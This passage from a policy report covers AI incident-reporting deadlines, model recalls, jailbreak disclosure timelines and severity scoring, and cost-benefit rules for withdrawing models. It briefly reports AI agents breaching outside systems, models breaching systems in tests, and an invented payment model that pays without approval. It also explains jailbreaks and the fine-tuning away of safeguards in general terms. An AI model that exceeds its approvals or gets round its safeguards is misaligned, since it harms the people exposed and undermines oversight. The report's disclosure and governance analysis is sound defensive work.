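There is less official guidance on which incidents count. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, and does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

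The three states also count their reporting deadlines from different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. Illinois gives 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York also gives 72 hours, counted either from that point or from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its investigation. OpenAI gave its investigation as the reason for its delay in telling Australia.

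The Australian breach caused no known injury or catastrophic damage, so it would probably have fallen outside the definition of a critical safety incident, and neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline would have applied. OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August 2026. If the deadlines had applied and run from that date, the 72-hour one would have expired on 15 August and the 15-day one on 27 August, both well before OpenAI told the agency.

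The reports also go to regulators, and neither Article 55 nor the incident-reporting sections of the state laws require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require a company to warn victims in some cases.

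These deadlines don't help while the developer is unaware of the incident. OpenAI took 55 days to notice the Australian incident. The EU code partly addresses this by asking companies to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report problems.

Penalties for missing a deadline may be too small to deter the largest companies. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the leading developers earn many times more. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these fines don't apply to them.

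### Who can order a withdrawal in the EU?

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission its main power over a general-purpose model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that the developer comply with certain duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's supply, or withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

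Failing to carry out a requested measure can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it could not have used them during the Hugging Face breach in July.

This procedure differs from the US government's use of export controls against Fable 5, when officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no detailed reasons. The Commission doesn't have to hold a dialogue first, so it could still move quickly in an emergency. Article 93 sets no numerical threshold for a withdrawal, so a developer can't tell from its text which test result would lead to one.

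In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left Article 93 unchanged but strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, which are products such as ChatGPT that companies build around models such as GPT-6 Astra. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, which would include Grok on X.

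For these products, the AI Office can inspect a company's offices, order the company to explain how a system works, and decide to restrict, withdraw or recall the system. It must notify the national authority concerned before taking such a decision. If a company ignores an order to correct a problem, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

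The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems made for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images because their makers failed to add reasonable safeguards. If it had applied in January 2026, xAI would have had to do more than block one route to Grok's image editing while another still worked.

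The Omnibus postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### How does the EU treat open-weight models?

Publishing a model's weights for free doesn't exempt it from the AI Act, because the Act counts supplying a model as part of a commercial activity as making it available on the market, even if nobody pays. Free open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows no such exemption from the duties for systemic-risk models. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and report serious incidents even if the weights are public.

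They will find this harder, because they may learn of an incident involving a private copy only from a victim, a researcher or the news.

The preamble to the Omnibus discusses what the new ban on sexual images requires when people get around a system's safeguards. The system's maker should take corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of release, and the preamble gives "open-source releases" as an example of a method. A company that keeps control of its system by offering it through a website might be expected to track misuse. The preamble also says safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

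This limit is sensible, since no developer can correct a file on someone else's computer, but it could also reward a company for giving up control. If an open-weight release lowers the standard for corrections afterwards, the developer should face a higher standard before release, when it can still act. The phrase "significant technical modification" is also open to dispute. Fine-tuning away a model's safeguards changes its weights, which sounds significant, but it costs little, and others can then download the result without doing any technical work.

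US state law is similarly unclear about derivatives. SB 53 treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so publishing weights triggers the duty to publish risk summaries. It is less clear whether the original developer must report an incident caused by someone else's altered version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft of the state's law, would have settled this by stating that the original trainer is not the "frontier developer" of a derivative made by an unaffiliated person. The final law left out that sentence, which removed a clear defence for the original developer but doesn't prove that legislators wanted it to be responsible.

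### What can US authorities order?

None of the three state laws lets officials withdraw or recall a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois come closest by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to include evidence that the model is safe. A company that fails to file in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

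President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) identifies three areas in the order: protecting federal systems and critical infrastructure, reviewing models before release under a voluntary programme, and enforcing existing criminal law.

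Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains how the review is meant to work. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

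The order explicitly does not require new models to be licensed or approved. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. It also suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* puts more weight on the lack of binding commitments, which lets companies choose when and how to take part.

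Events in the following weeks support Mondaq's view. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to cooperate. But this pressure comes from the government's willingness to use a law written for other purposes, and developers have little idea what they must do to avoid a withdrawal.

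The review programme reportedly leaves out open-weight models, a gap that MacCarthy wants to close. Early review matters most for these models, because the review period may be the last time anyone can change every copy.

### What could a court do?

A state can also sue under laws not written specifically for AI incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

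OpenAI's technical report is likely to be important to that claim because it describes several warnings in the weeks before the break-in. California can cite these as evidence that OpenAI should have expected something worse. OpenAI can answer that its staff closed the gaps they knew about and that nobody had seen agents coordinate an attack on this scale before.

A lawsuit can address harm that falls below SB 53's thresholds, because it doesn't depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident under that law. But lawsuits are slow, and by the time California filed its case, four months after the attack, OpenAI had already shut down the internal model. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a practice while a case continues. The British MP Jess Asato is instead seeking an order that would make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Neither courts nor regulators can retrieve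 weights that have already been downloaded.

Lawsuits may make companies less open. California can use the timeline in OpenAI's report against the company, so another developer's lawyers might advise publishing less. Because a company can't avoid a legal duty to report by keeping quiet, such a duty reduces this problem, but only for the incidents it covers.

### What would it mean to recall a file?

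A manufacturer recalling cars has several advantages that the developer of an open-weight model lacks. Each car has its own identification number, and the manufacturer can use registration records to write to the owner. The repair is free, and the owner usually wants a safe car. Even so, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that about a quarter of recalled vehicles went unrepaired.

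A hosted model is easier to recall than a car. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every user lost access within hours, although the company could not take back answers the model had already given. An open-weight model is much harder to recall because the developer has no list of owners. People can also copy the weights after the recall begins, which they cannot do with a faulty car, so the number of dangerous copies could rise.

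Drug recalls are a more practical template because they can stop at different levels, which US regulators call the "depth" of a recall. A company may retrieve a drug from wholesalers only, from wholesalers and pharmacies, or from patients as well. For an open-weight model, the shallowest level would be removing the official files. The next would be getting other platforms and cloud companies to stop supplying and running the model and its known derivatives. The deepest would be asking businesses and individuals to delete their own copies.

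The AI Act's definitions partly fit this approach. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return, removal from service or disabling, so a measure can count as a recall without reaching every copy. However, the definition covers AI systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 93 uses "recall" for models without defining it separately, so a developer wouldn't know how far a recall had to reach.

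Article 93 is also addressed to the model's provider. It would let the Commission ask Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3 if the model has systemic risk, but it wouldn't by itself let the Commission order Hugging Face or a cloud company to remove their copies. National authorities would normally supervise other companies' products built on the model, so a recall that included those copies and products could require many separate decisions under different powers.

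In the invented figures for the payment model, cooperating hosts accounted for 70% of ordinary use and 10% of deliberate fraud. Suppose the hosts shut the model down, and private copies accounting for three-quarters of the remaining ordinary use were deleted, which is about the proportion of recalled cars that are repaired. The recall would then end 92.5% of ordinary use. It would end at most 10% of the fraud if no criminals deleted their copies, and less if those using the hosts found a copy elsewhere. The recall could still be worthwhile for early payments, where most of the harm comes from businesses that would cooperate.

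## How well do software vulnerability deadlines fit AI models?

Whether a developer corrects a model or recalls it, someone has to decide who hears about the problem first and when to tell the public. The software industry usually handles this through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it and then, after an agreed time, tells the public. Several AI companies and researchers want to treat flaws in models the same way, but the practice was developed around patches that users can install.

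### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a bank's phone app that lets strangers read customers' statements. The researcher reports it privately, the bank confirms it and writes a patch, and customers install the update. The researcher then publishes the details. The flaw also gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue that security staff use to check their own systems.

If the bank doesn't answer, or if several companies' products share the flaw, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on a security mailing list in October 2000.

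Deadlines exist because a company can otherwise leave a secret flaw unrepaired with few consequences. CERT/CC adds that researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must release everything themselves to force the company to act. CERT/CC publishes before its usual deadline if attackers are already using a flaw, and after it if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

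Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allowed more time. From 2021, its *90+30 policy* gave a company 90 days to produce a patch. If the company met that deadline, its users got another 30 days to install the patch before Project Zero published the details of the flaw. Project Zero would therefore publish on day 77 if the company released a patch on day 47, and on day 90 if it released none.

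### Shorter deadlines because of AI

Project Zero replaced this rule on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the company has done, and will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team also now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it has less time to negotiate over each one.

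Under the new rule, the earlier a company releases a patch, the more time its users have to install it. A patch released on day 47 gives them 43 days, up from 30, but one released on day 83 gives them only 7.

Three days later, Anthropic shortened the deadlines it sets when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as the main reason, since if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

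| Organisation | Time from report to publication, December 2026 | Announced change | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Usually sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

An invented example shows how much rediscovery matters. If criminals have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each week, the chance that they find it within 90 days is about 23%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the 90-day chance rises to about 74%. Cutting the deadline to 30 days lowers it to about 36%, still above the original 23%.

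A shorter deadline helps only if companies can meet it. Software companies told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users to unrepaired flaws. They also warned that some firms would rush to repair flaws that have a deadline before more serious flaws that have none, and that others would stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in its change for these reasons. CERT/CC considers even 45 days difficult for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. Anthropic has not kept strictly to its own limit. Some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished in November, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

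Neither announcement mentions jailbreaks. The shorter deadlines are for flaws in ordinary software, which AI has made easier to find.

### The EU's 24-hour reports

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for telling the authorities, which are separate from any deadline for telling the public. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an online guide to the law's reporting rules, the maker of a product that contains software must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month of the notification.

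These duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). The law's other main duties follow in December 2027. Makers file their reports on a single online platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) described it as live by mid-September. The national response team that receives a report passes it to its counterparts in countries where the product is available, but can delay this in exceptional circumstances, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

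The law covers AI models unevenly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises official guidance that the law covers software users download or install, but usually not software that runs remotely. A chatbot on a website may therefore fall outside the law, even though its developer could correct it within hours. The same chatbot inside a phone app might be covered, because the law includes remote processing that an installed product needs to work.

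Downloaded weights look more like a covered product, but free open-source software generally doesn't count as placed on the market unless its maker earns money from it another way. The Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance.

The duty may instead fall on a company that builds on the model. The law firm CMS says that a business counts as the manufacturer if it builds an AI model into its own product and sells that product under its own name. CMS also says that fine-tuning a model is a strong sign of a substantial modification, which likewise makes a business the manufacturer. If an accounting firm sold a program built on the open-weight payment model, it could have 24 hours to report an attack on a model it didn't train.

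The law would do little about a jailbreak that only a researcher has found, since the duty to report a flaw begins when attackers exploit it. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, so the 14 days may never start if nobody can fix the weights.

### How do people report flaws in AI models?

Someone who finds a flaw in a model often doesn't know whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI* (2026). One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

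Companies were also slow to decide they wanted such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of companies' disclosure policies, looked at attacks that copy a model by querying it. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no company stated that its policy covered them until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

A larger problem is that one jailbreak may work on several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send the same report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. It has six required fields, and further questions appear only where they apply. It accepts reports of any flaw, including one that has harmed nobody.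 This broad definition of a flaw comes from a 2025 proposal by Longpre and other researchers.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to tell everyone, but the recipients still have to agree on when to publish. In late July 2026, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular considered this a single issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. A coordinator could have set one date for all of them.

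Sending reports to more people also creates risks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their form reduces this danger because it can produce a report without storing it, but reports could still leak from any recipient's inbox.

Researchers also need legal protection. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so researchers who test them could lose their accounts or be sued. Longpre and colleagues call for a "safe harbor" that would protect people who research and report flaws in good faith. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. A safe harbor could be limited to researchers who report promptly, take no more data than the test needs and leave other people's systems alone.

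### How severe is a jailbreak?

During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and US officials had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A fuller draft followed after Fable 5's return, with four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
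- Breadth is how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level, for example if a jailbreak has no fix in the near term, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero and the scoring stops.

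Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but one that helps a model find it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner already detects it.

By this measure, Amazon's jailbreak might have scored zero, since weaker models could produce the same results. But a reviewer who stopped at zero would not score how broadly the technique worked. Trying a jailbreak on hard tasks before scoring its capability gain would be safer, especially when the company that scores it also sells the model.

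Under these criteria, a jailbreak of an open-weight model could rate higher because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. One company's open-weight release could also lower the score for a jailbreak of another company's hosted model, because attackers gain less from that jailbreak once they can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity. The draft severity scale sets no deadlines for fixing or publishing less severe jailbreaks.

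An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has since taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. The system is still a proposal, and companies could agree on a rating but disagree about how quickly to act on it.

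0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report AI flaws, scores jailbreaks partly by how many companies' models they affect, which none of Anthropic's four criteria measures. Under the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak that works on the models of all five companies tested scores two points more out of ten than an otherwise equal one that works on a single company's. Counting the affected companies helps in deciding whom to tell, because a modest jailbreak that affects five companies needs more coordination than a severe one that affects only one.

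### Do the assumptions behind deadlines hold?

A deadline is meant to make a company produce a fix, so it works best when a fix is possible. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, classifies a problem as a security vulnerability only if a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. This category includes the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, and Transluce tells developers about these in advance. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

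Jailbreaks of hosted models can fit an ordinary software deadline. Anthropic had a new classifier against the Amazon technique 18 days after the government's order, well within CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. But a model's tendency to do something like make payments without approval may take months of retraining to fix. A developer with only 45 days might rush out a filter and call the problem solved.

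Software vulnerability deadlines also assume that the fix reaches users. Users of hosted models get it without installing anything, so a grace period like Project Zero's old 30 days would serve little purpose. With open-weight models, the fix may reach few users however long the grace period is.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes how a chip maker may have a patch ready long before phone makers include it in their updates. Makers of derivative models are in a similar position to the phone makers, but many have no contract with the original developer and no customers demanding an update.

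Fixes to a model are also harder to verify than software patches. An engineer can often test a patch by repeating the attack that used to work. A model may refuse a jailbreak nine times and comply the tenth, so the developer has to measure how often the jailbreak works. To be 95% confident that it now works less than 1% of the time, a tester would need to see about 300 independent attempts fail. That result would apply only to the wording tested, and a slightly different prompt might still work.

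Software companies and researchers also argue about fixes. Silvanovich says Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a company before they agreed on whether a flaw was fixed. Project Zero will still track fixes, but its publication date no longer depends on them. This part of the new policy would suit hosted models well, because a developer couldn't delay publication by arguing over whether a 99% success rate counts as a fix.

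When software products from different companies share a flawed component, one patch to that component may fix them all. A jailbreak can affect models that share no component, so each developer has to test and fix its own model, and the first to publish may expose the rest. The deadline should therefore allow for the slowest developer making a serious effort, with a firm limit so that one company can't delay the others indefinitely.

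The last assumption is that publication helps defenders more than attackers. People can often respond to a published software flaw by installing an update, but most potential victims of a published jailbreak have nothing to install, because someone who receives a fake invoice has no control over the model that wrote it. Publishing a jailbreak does help other developers test their models, and it lets researchers check a company's claims. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) says that researchers learned much of what is known about weaknesses in language models by studying open-weight models, then applied it to closed ones. But it also says that finding such weaknesses depends mainly on computing power, and that attackers may have more reason to pay for it because they profit directly.

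Publishing a flaw in a model's own behaviour helps ordinary users much more than publishing a software vulnerability does. A firm that learns that the payment model sometimes skips approval can set its banking software that same day to block unapproved payments.

### Who should hear first, and how much?

A finder can tell the public that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the company, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis argued that this would alert companies that build on the product without giving attackers a blueprint.

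AI has weakened that argument for software. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour of what it involved, in time to have exploited it before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but it shows that even a vague warning can help an attacker if it points to the right part of a program.

With models, the risk of an early warning depends on how much it reveals to attackers. Attackers already assume that most models have jailbreaks, so they learn very little from an announcement that one exists. They learn more if the warning names the kind of misuse, but customers may need this information to protect themselves. The wording of the prompts is rarely useful to customers, so a developer can leave it out.

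Withholding details prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer has fixed the problem or is exaggerating its success. Trusted testers could solve this by receiving the full method and publishing only their results. CAISI did something similar with Fable 5's safeguards, although the public learned its verdict through Anthropic.

CERT/CC provides a precedent for telling hosts and defenders before the public. It shares information early with critical infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk and with trusted people who can help solve the problem, sometimes including companies whose products don't have the flaw. For an open-weight model, the equivalent group would include the cloud companies that run it, the platforms that store it and the makers of its most popular derivatives. A leak becomes more likely as more people know, so the developer could start with the few hosts that serve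 most users. A host needs examples of the jailbreak to test a filter, but a hospital that uses the model may need only a warning and advice.

### One jailbreak, three timelines

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes the payment model write convincing fake invoices, which it normally refuses to do. The jailbreak also works on another company's hosted model, and there is no sign that criminals know about it. The table gives a suggested timeline for each version of the payment model. No AI standard sets these dates, so they are a judgement based on the software rules.

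| Time since the report | Internal model | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Researcher tells the developer | Researcher tells the developer | Researcher tells the developer and a coordinator |
| By day 2 | Developer warns the other company | Developer adjusts its filters and warns the other company | Developer warns the other company and the largest hosts, with examples for their filters |
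| By day 7 | Developer limits risky internal uses | Researcher tests the correction | Developer warns the public about the misuse, without the prompts |
| By day 30 | Other company corrects its released model | Researcher publishes the method | Developer offers a corrected version; hosts confirm their filters work |
| After that | Launch waits until the correction passes its tests; the system card describes the flaw | Developer keeps testing new variations | Coordinator decides by day 45 whether to publish the method, and gives its reasons |

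A publication deadline would add little pressure to fix the internal model, because no customer is waiting for a fix. The pressure comes from the launch instead. The developer should launch only once the model passes the tests, since a fixed launch date would tempt staff to accept a weak correction. The other company's model is already public, so the researcher can still hold that company to the 30-day deadline.

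Thirty days is demanding but realistic for the hosted model, judging by Anthropic's 18 days. If the new filter isn't ready by then, the developer can stop the model from writing invoices at all until it is. A software company often has no such temporary measure for programs on its customers' computers, so the developer of a hosted model has less excuse for missing a deadline. The developer might need extra time if hospitals or other essential services depended on the feature.

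For the open-weight model, the deadline should apply to tasks the developer can finish, such as warning users, helping hosts install filters and publishing a corrected version. It can't depend on every copy being patched, because some people will keep the original weights for as long as they find them useful.

Keeping the prompts secret also doesn't stop a criminal who has a private copy without safeguards, because that person doesn't need the jailbreak. Secrecy mainly protects users of the hosted copies and of the other company's model. Once both have working corrections, the coordinator has little reason to withhold the method. If a major host still has no filter on day 45, the coordinator could wait longer, but it should set a new date so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

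All three timelines would have to be shorter if criminals began using the jailbreak. Seven days, as in Project Zero's and Anthropic's rules, would then be a sensible limit for a public warning. But publishing the prompts for the open-weight version that soon would be unwise, because many more criminals could start using them before the hosts finished their filters.

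## Should the same evidence lead to a different response after release?

The same finding can call for different steps before and after release, even if everyone applies the same standard of evidence. People disagree about whether the standard itself should change. Some want one threshold of risk for every model, while others want a stricter one either before or after release. Others would ignore release status and consider who controls the model and who is exposed to it.

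### Four positions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a single threshold. He compares frontier models with aircraft and proposes compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model falls short, he wants its release "blocked or reversed". In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose that companies sort models by expected harm and decide in advance how to respond to each tier. A fixed threshold is predictable, and a company can't escape it by launching early. But a company can't reverse a release once people have downloaded the weights.

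The argument for a stricter threshold before release is that waiting does little harm while nobody depends on the model, and that release may be irreversible. Özcan and colleagues would allow open-weight releases only with "credible evidence" that the risks can be effectively mitigated. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* quotes a public comment by Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to offer a model through a controlled service first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period. Anthropic's pause of November 2026, which Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, applies to new frontier models but not to those already on sale.

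One objection to a strict standard before release is that evidence is weakest then, so the standard would hold back some harmless models. Amodei describes this as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Supporters can reply that a developer can release a harmless model later, but can't recall a harmful one once people have the weights.

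Hardly anyone argues explicitly for a stricter threshold after release, but some come close. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called for a temporary recall of these agents, comparing them to a car with defective brakes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing the most severe risks to released models, and to internal models only in some cases. The argument for a stricter threshold is that a faulty model puts customers and third parties at risk every day it stays on the market, and the third parties never agreed to that risk.

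Marcus was responding to Anthropic's report of unintended actions by Claude, but those actions occurred during evaluations and internal use. This weakens the case for treating internal models more gently. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, also used the example of faulty brakes to defend OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If faulty brakes justify both cancelling a launch and issuing a recall, the comparison supports using the same threshold before and after release more than it supports a stricter one after release.

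Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that rules should give each party duties for the part it controls. A developer controls a model's training and release, a company that builds a product on the model controls what the product can access, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. In his view, a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Solaiman and colleagues similarly argue that access determines outcomes more directly than release does.

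Like the EU's treatment of open-source releases, this approach could reward a developer for giving up control. The best reply is that the developer controls the decision to publish, so its duties should be heaviest at that point.

### A simple decision rule

A developer or regulator can apply one rule to all models: take an action when the expected harm it would prevent outweighs its downsides.

Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, with the size of each multiplied by its probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, defines risk this way and notes that a model's risk can change with the conditions in which people use it. The reach of a response is the share of expected harm it prevents. The response's cost includes losses to both customers and the developer.

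The payment model paid early in 3 of 200 test runs, or 1.5%. At a million payments a day, it would make 450,000 early payments in a 30-day month. The manager would have approved most of them anyway. If 1 in 100 early payments is a mistake that loses the firm an average of $2,000, the expected harm is $9 million a month. The developer needs a month to retrain the model. The table compares the developer's options during that month, assuming that the internal model would be used as much as the released one if it launched on schedule.

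| Model (invented figures) | Possible action | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented | Cost | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Delay the launch by a month | 100% | $9 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Hosted | Switch the model off for a month | 100% | $9 million | $20 million | No |
| Hosted | Add a classifier | 95% | $8.55 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Open-weight | Remove the official files | 10% | $0.9 million | $3 million | No |
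| Open-weight | Help the main hosts add a classifier | 66.5% | $6 million | $1 million | Yes |

Switching off the hosted model disrupts firms that have rebuilt their payment work around it. The classifier's main burden is the staff time needed to release proper payments it stops by mistake. For the open-weight model, both measures are more limited. Removing the files affects only people who haven't downloaded them yet, and a classifier that catches 95% of early payments can protect only the 70% of use that runs on cooperating hosts.

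Under the rule, the same finding leads to three different actions. Compared with doing nothing, delaying the launch is worthwhile if the rate of early payments is above 0.5%, switching off the hosted model if it is above about 3.3%, and removing the open-weight files if it is above 5%. If the rate is between 0.5% and 3.3%, the developer should hold back an unreleased model but keep a hosted one running, preferably with the classifier.

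The standard looks stricter before release only because the costs differ. Suppose the hosted model had been on sale for only three days and customers could easily return to an older one, so that switching it off cost $2 million. The shutdown would then be worthwhile at any rate above about 0.3%, which is lower than the rate that justifies delaying the launch. A working classifier would change the result again, because a shutdown would then prevent only the remaining $450,000 of harm.

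Three early payments in 200 runs are too few to settle these decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.3% to 4.3%, which includes the flip points for both the delay and the $20 million shutdown. If testers found 30 early payments in 2,000 runs, the interval would narrow to about 1% to 2.1%, and both decisions would be much more secure. A result from the internal version may not hold for the hosted one, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant tests when a model's training, tools or form of release changes.

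The other figures are guesses too, and a company can choose guesses that suit it, which is a good reason to have someone else check them. But a company that uses no figures is still guessing, and its guesses are harder to challenge.

A more serious objection is that the rule adds up gains and losses for different people. A firm that loses money because of an early payment gets nothing from the convenience of other customers. A regulator could allow for this by giving more weight to harm suffered by people who don't benefit from the model. If it counted the losses in the example three times, the harm would be $27 million and the rule would justify the $20 million shutdown. For disasters that could kill many people, where nobody can estimate the probability well, a fixed limit that no saving can override is safer than a calculation.

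### The value of keeping an option open

The simple rule uses present evidence to compare acting with not acting. It leaves out the possibility of learning more before making an irreversible choice.

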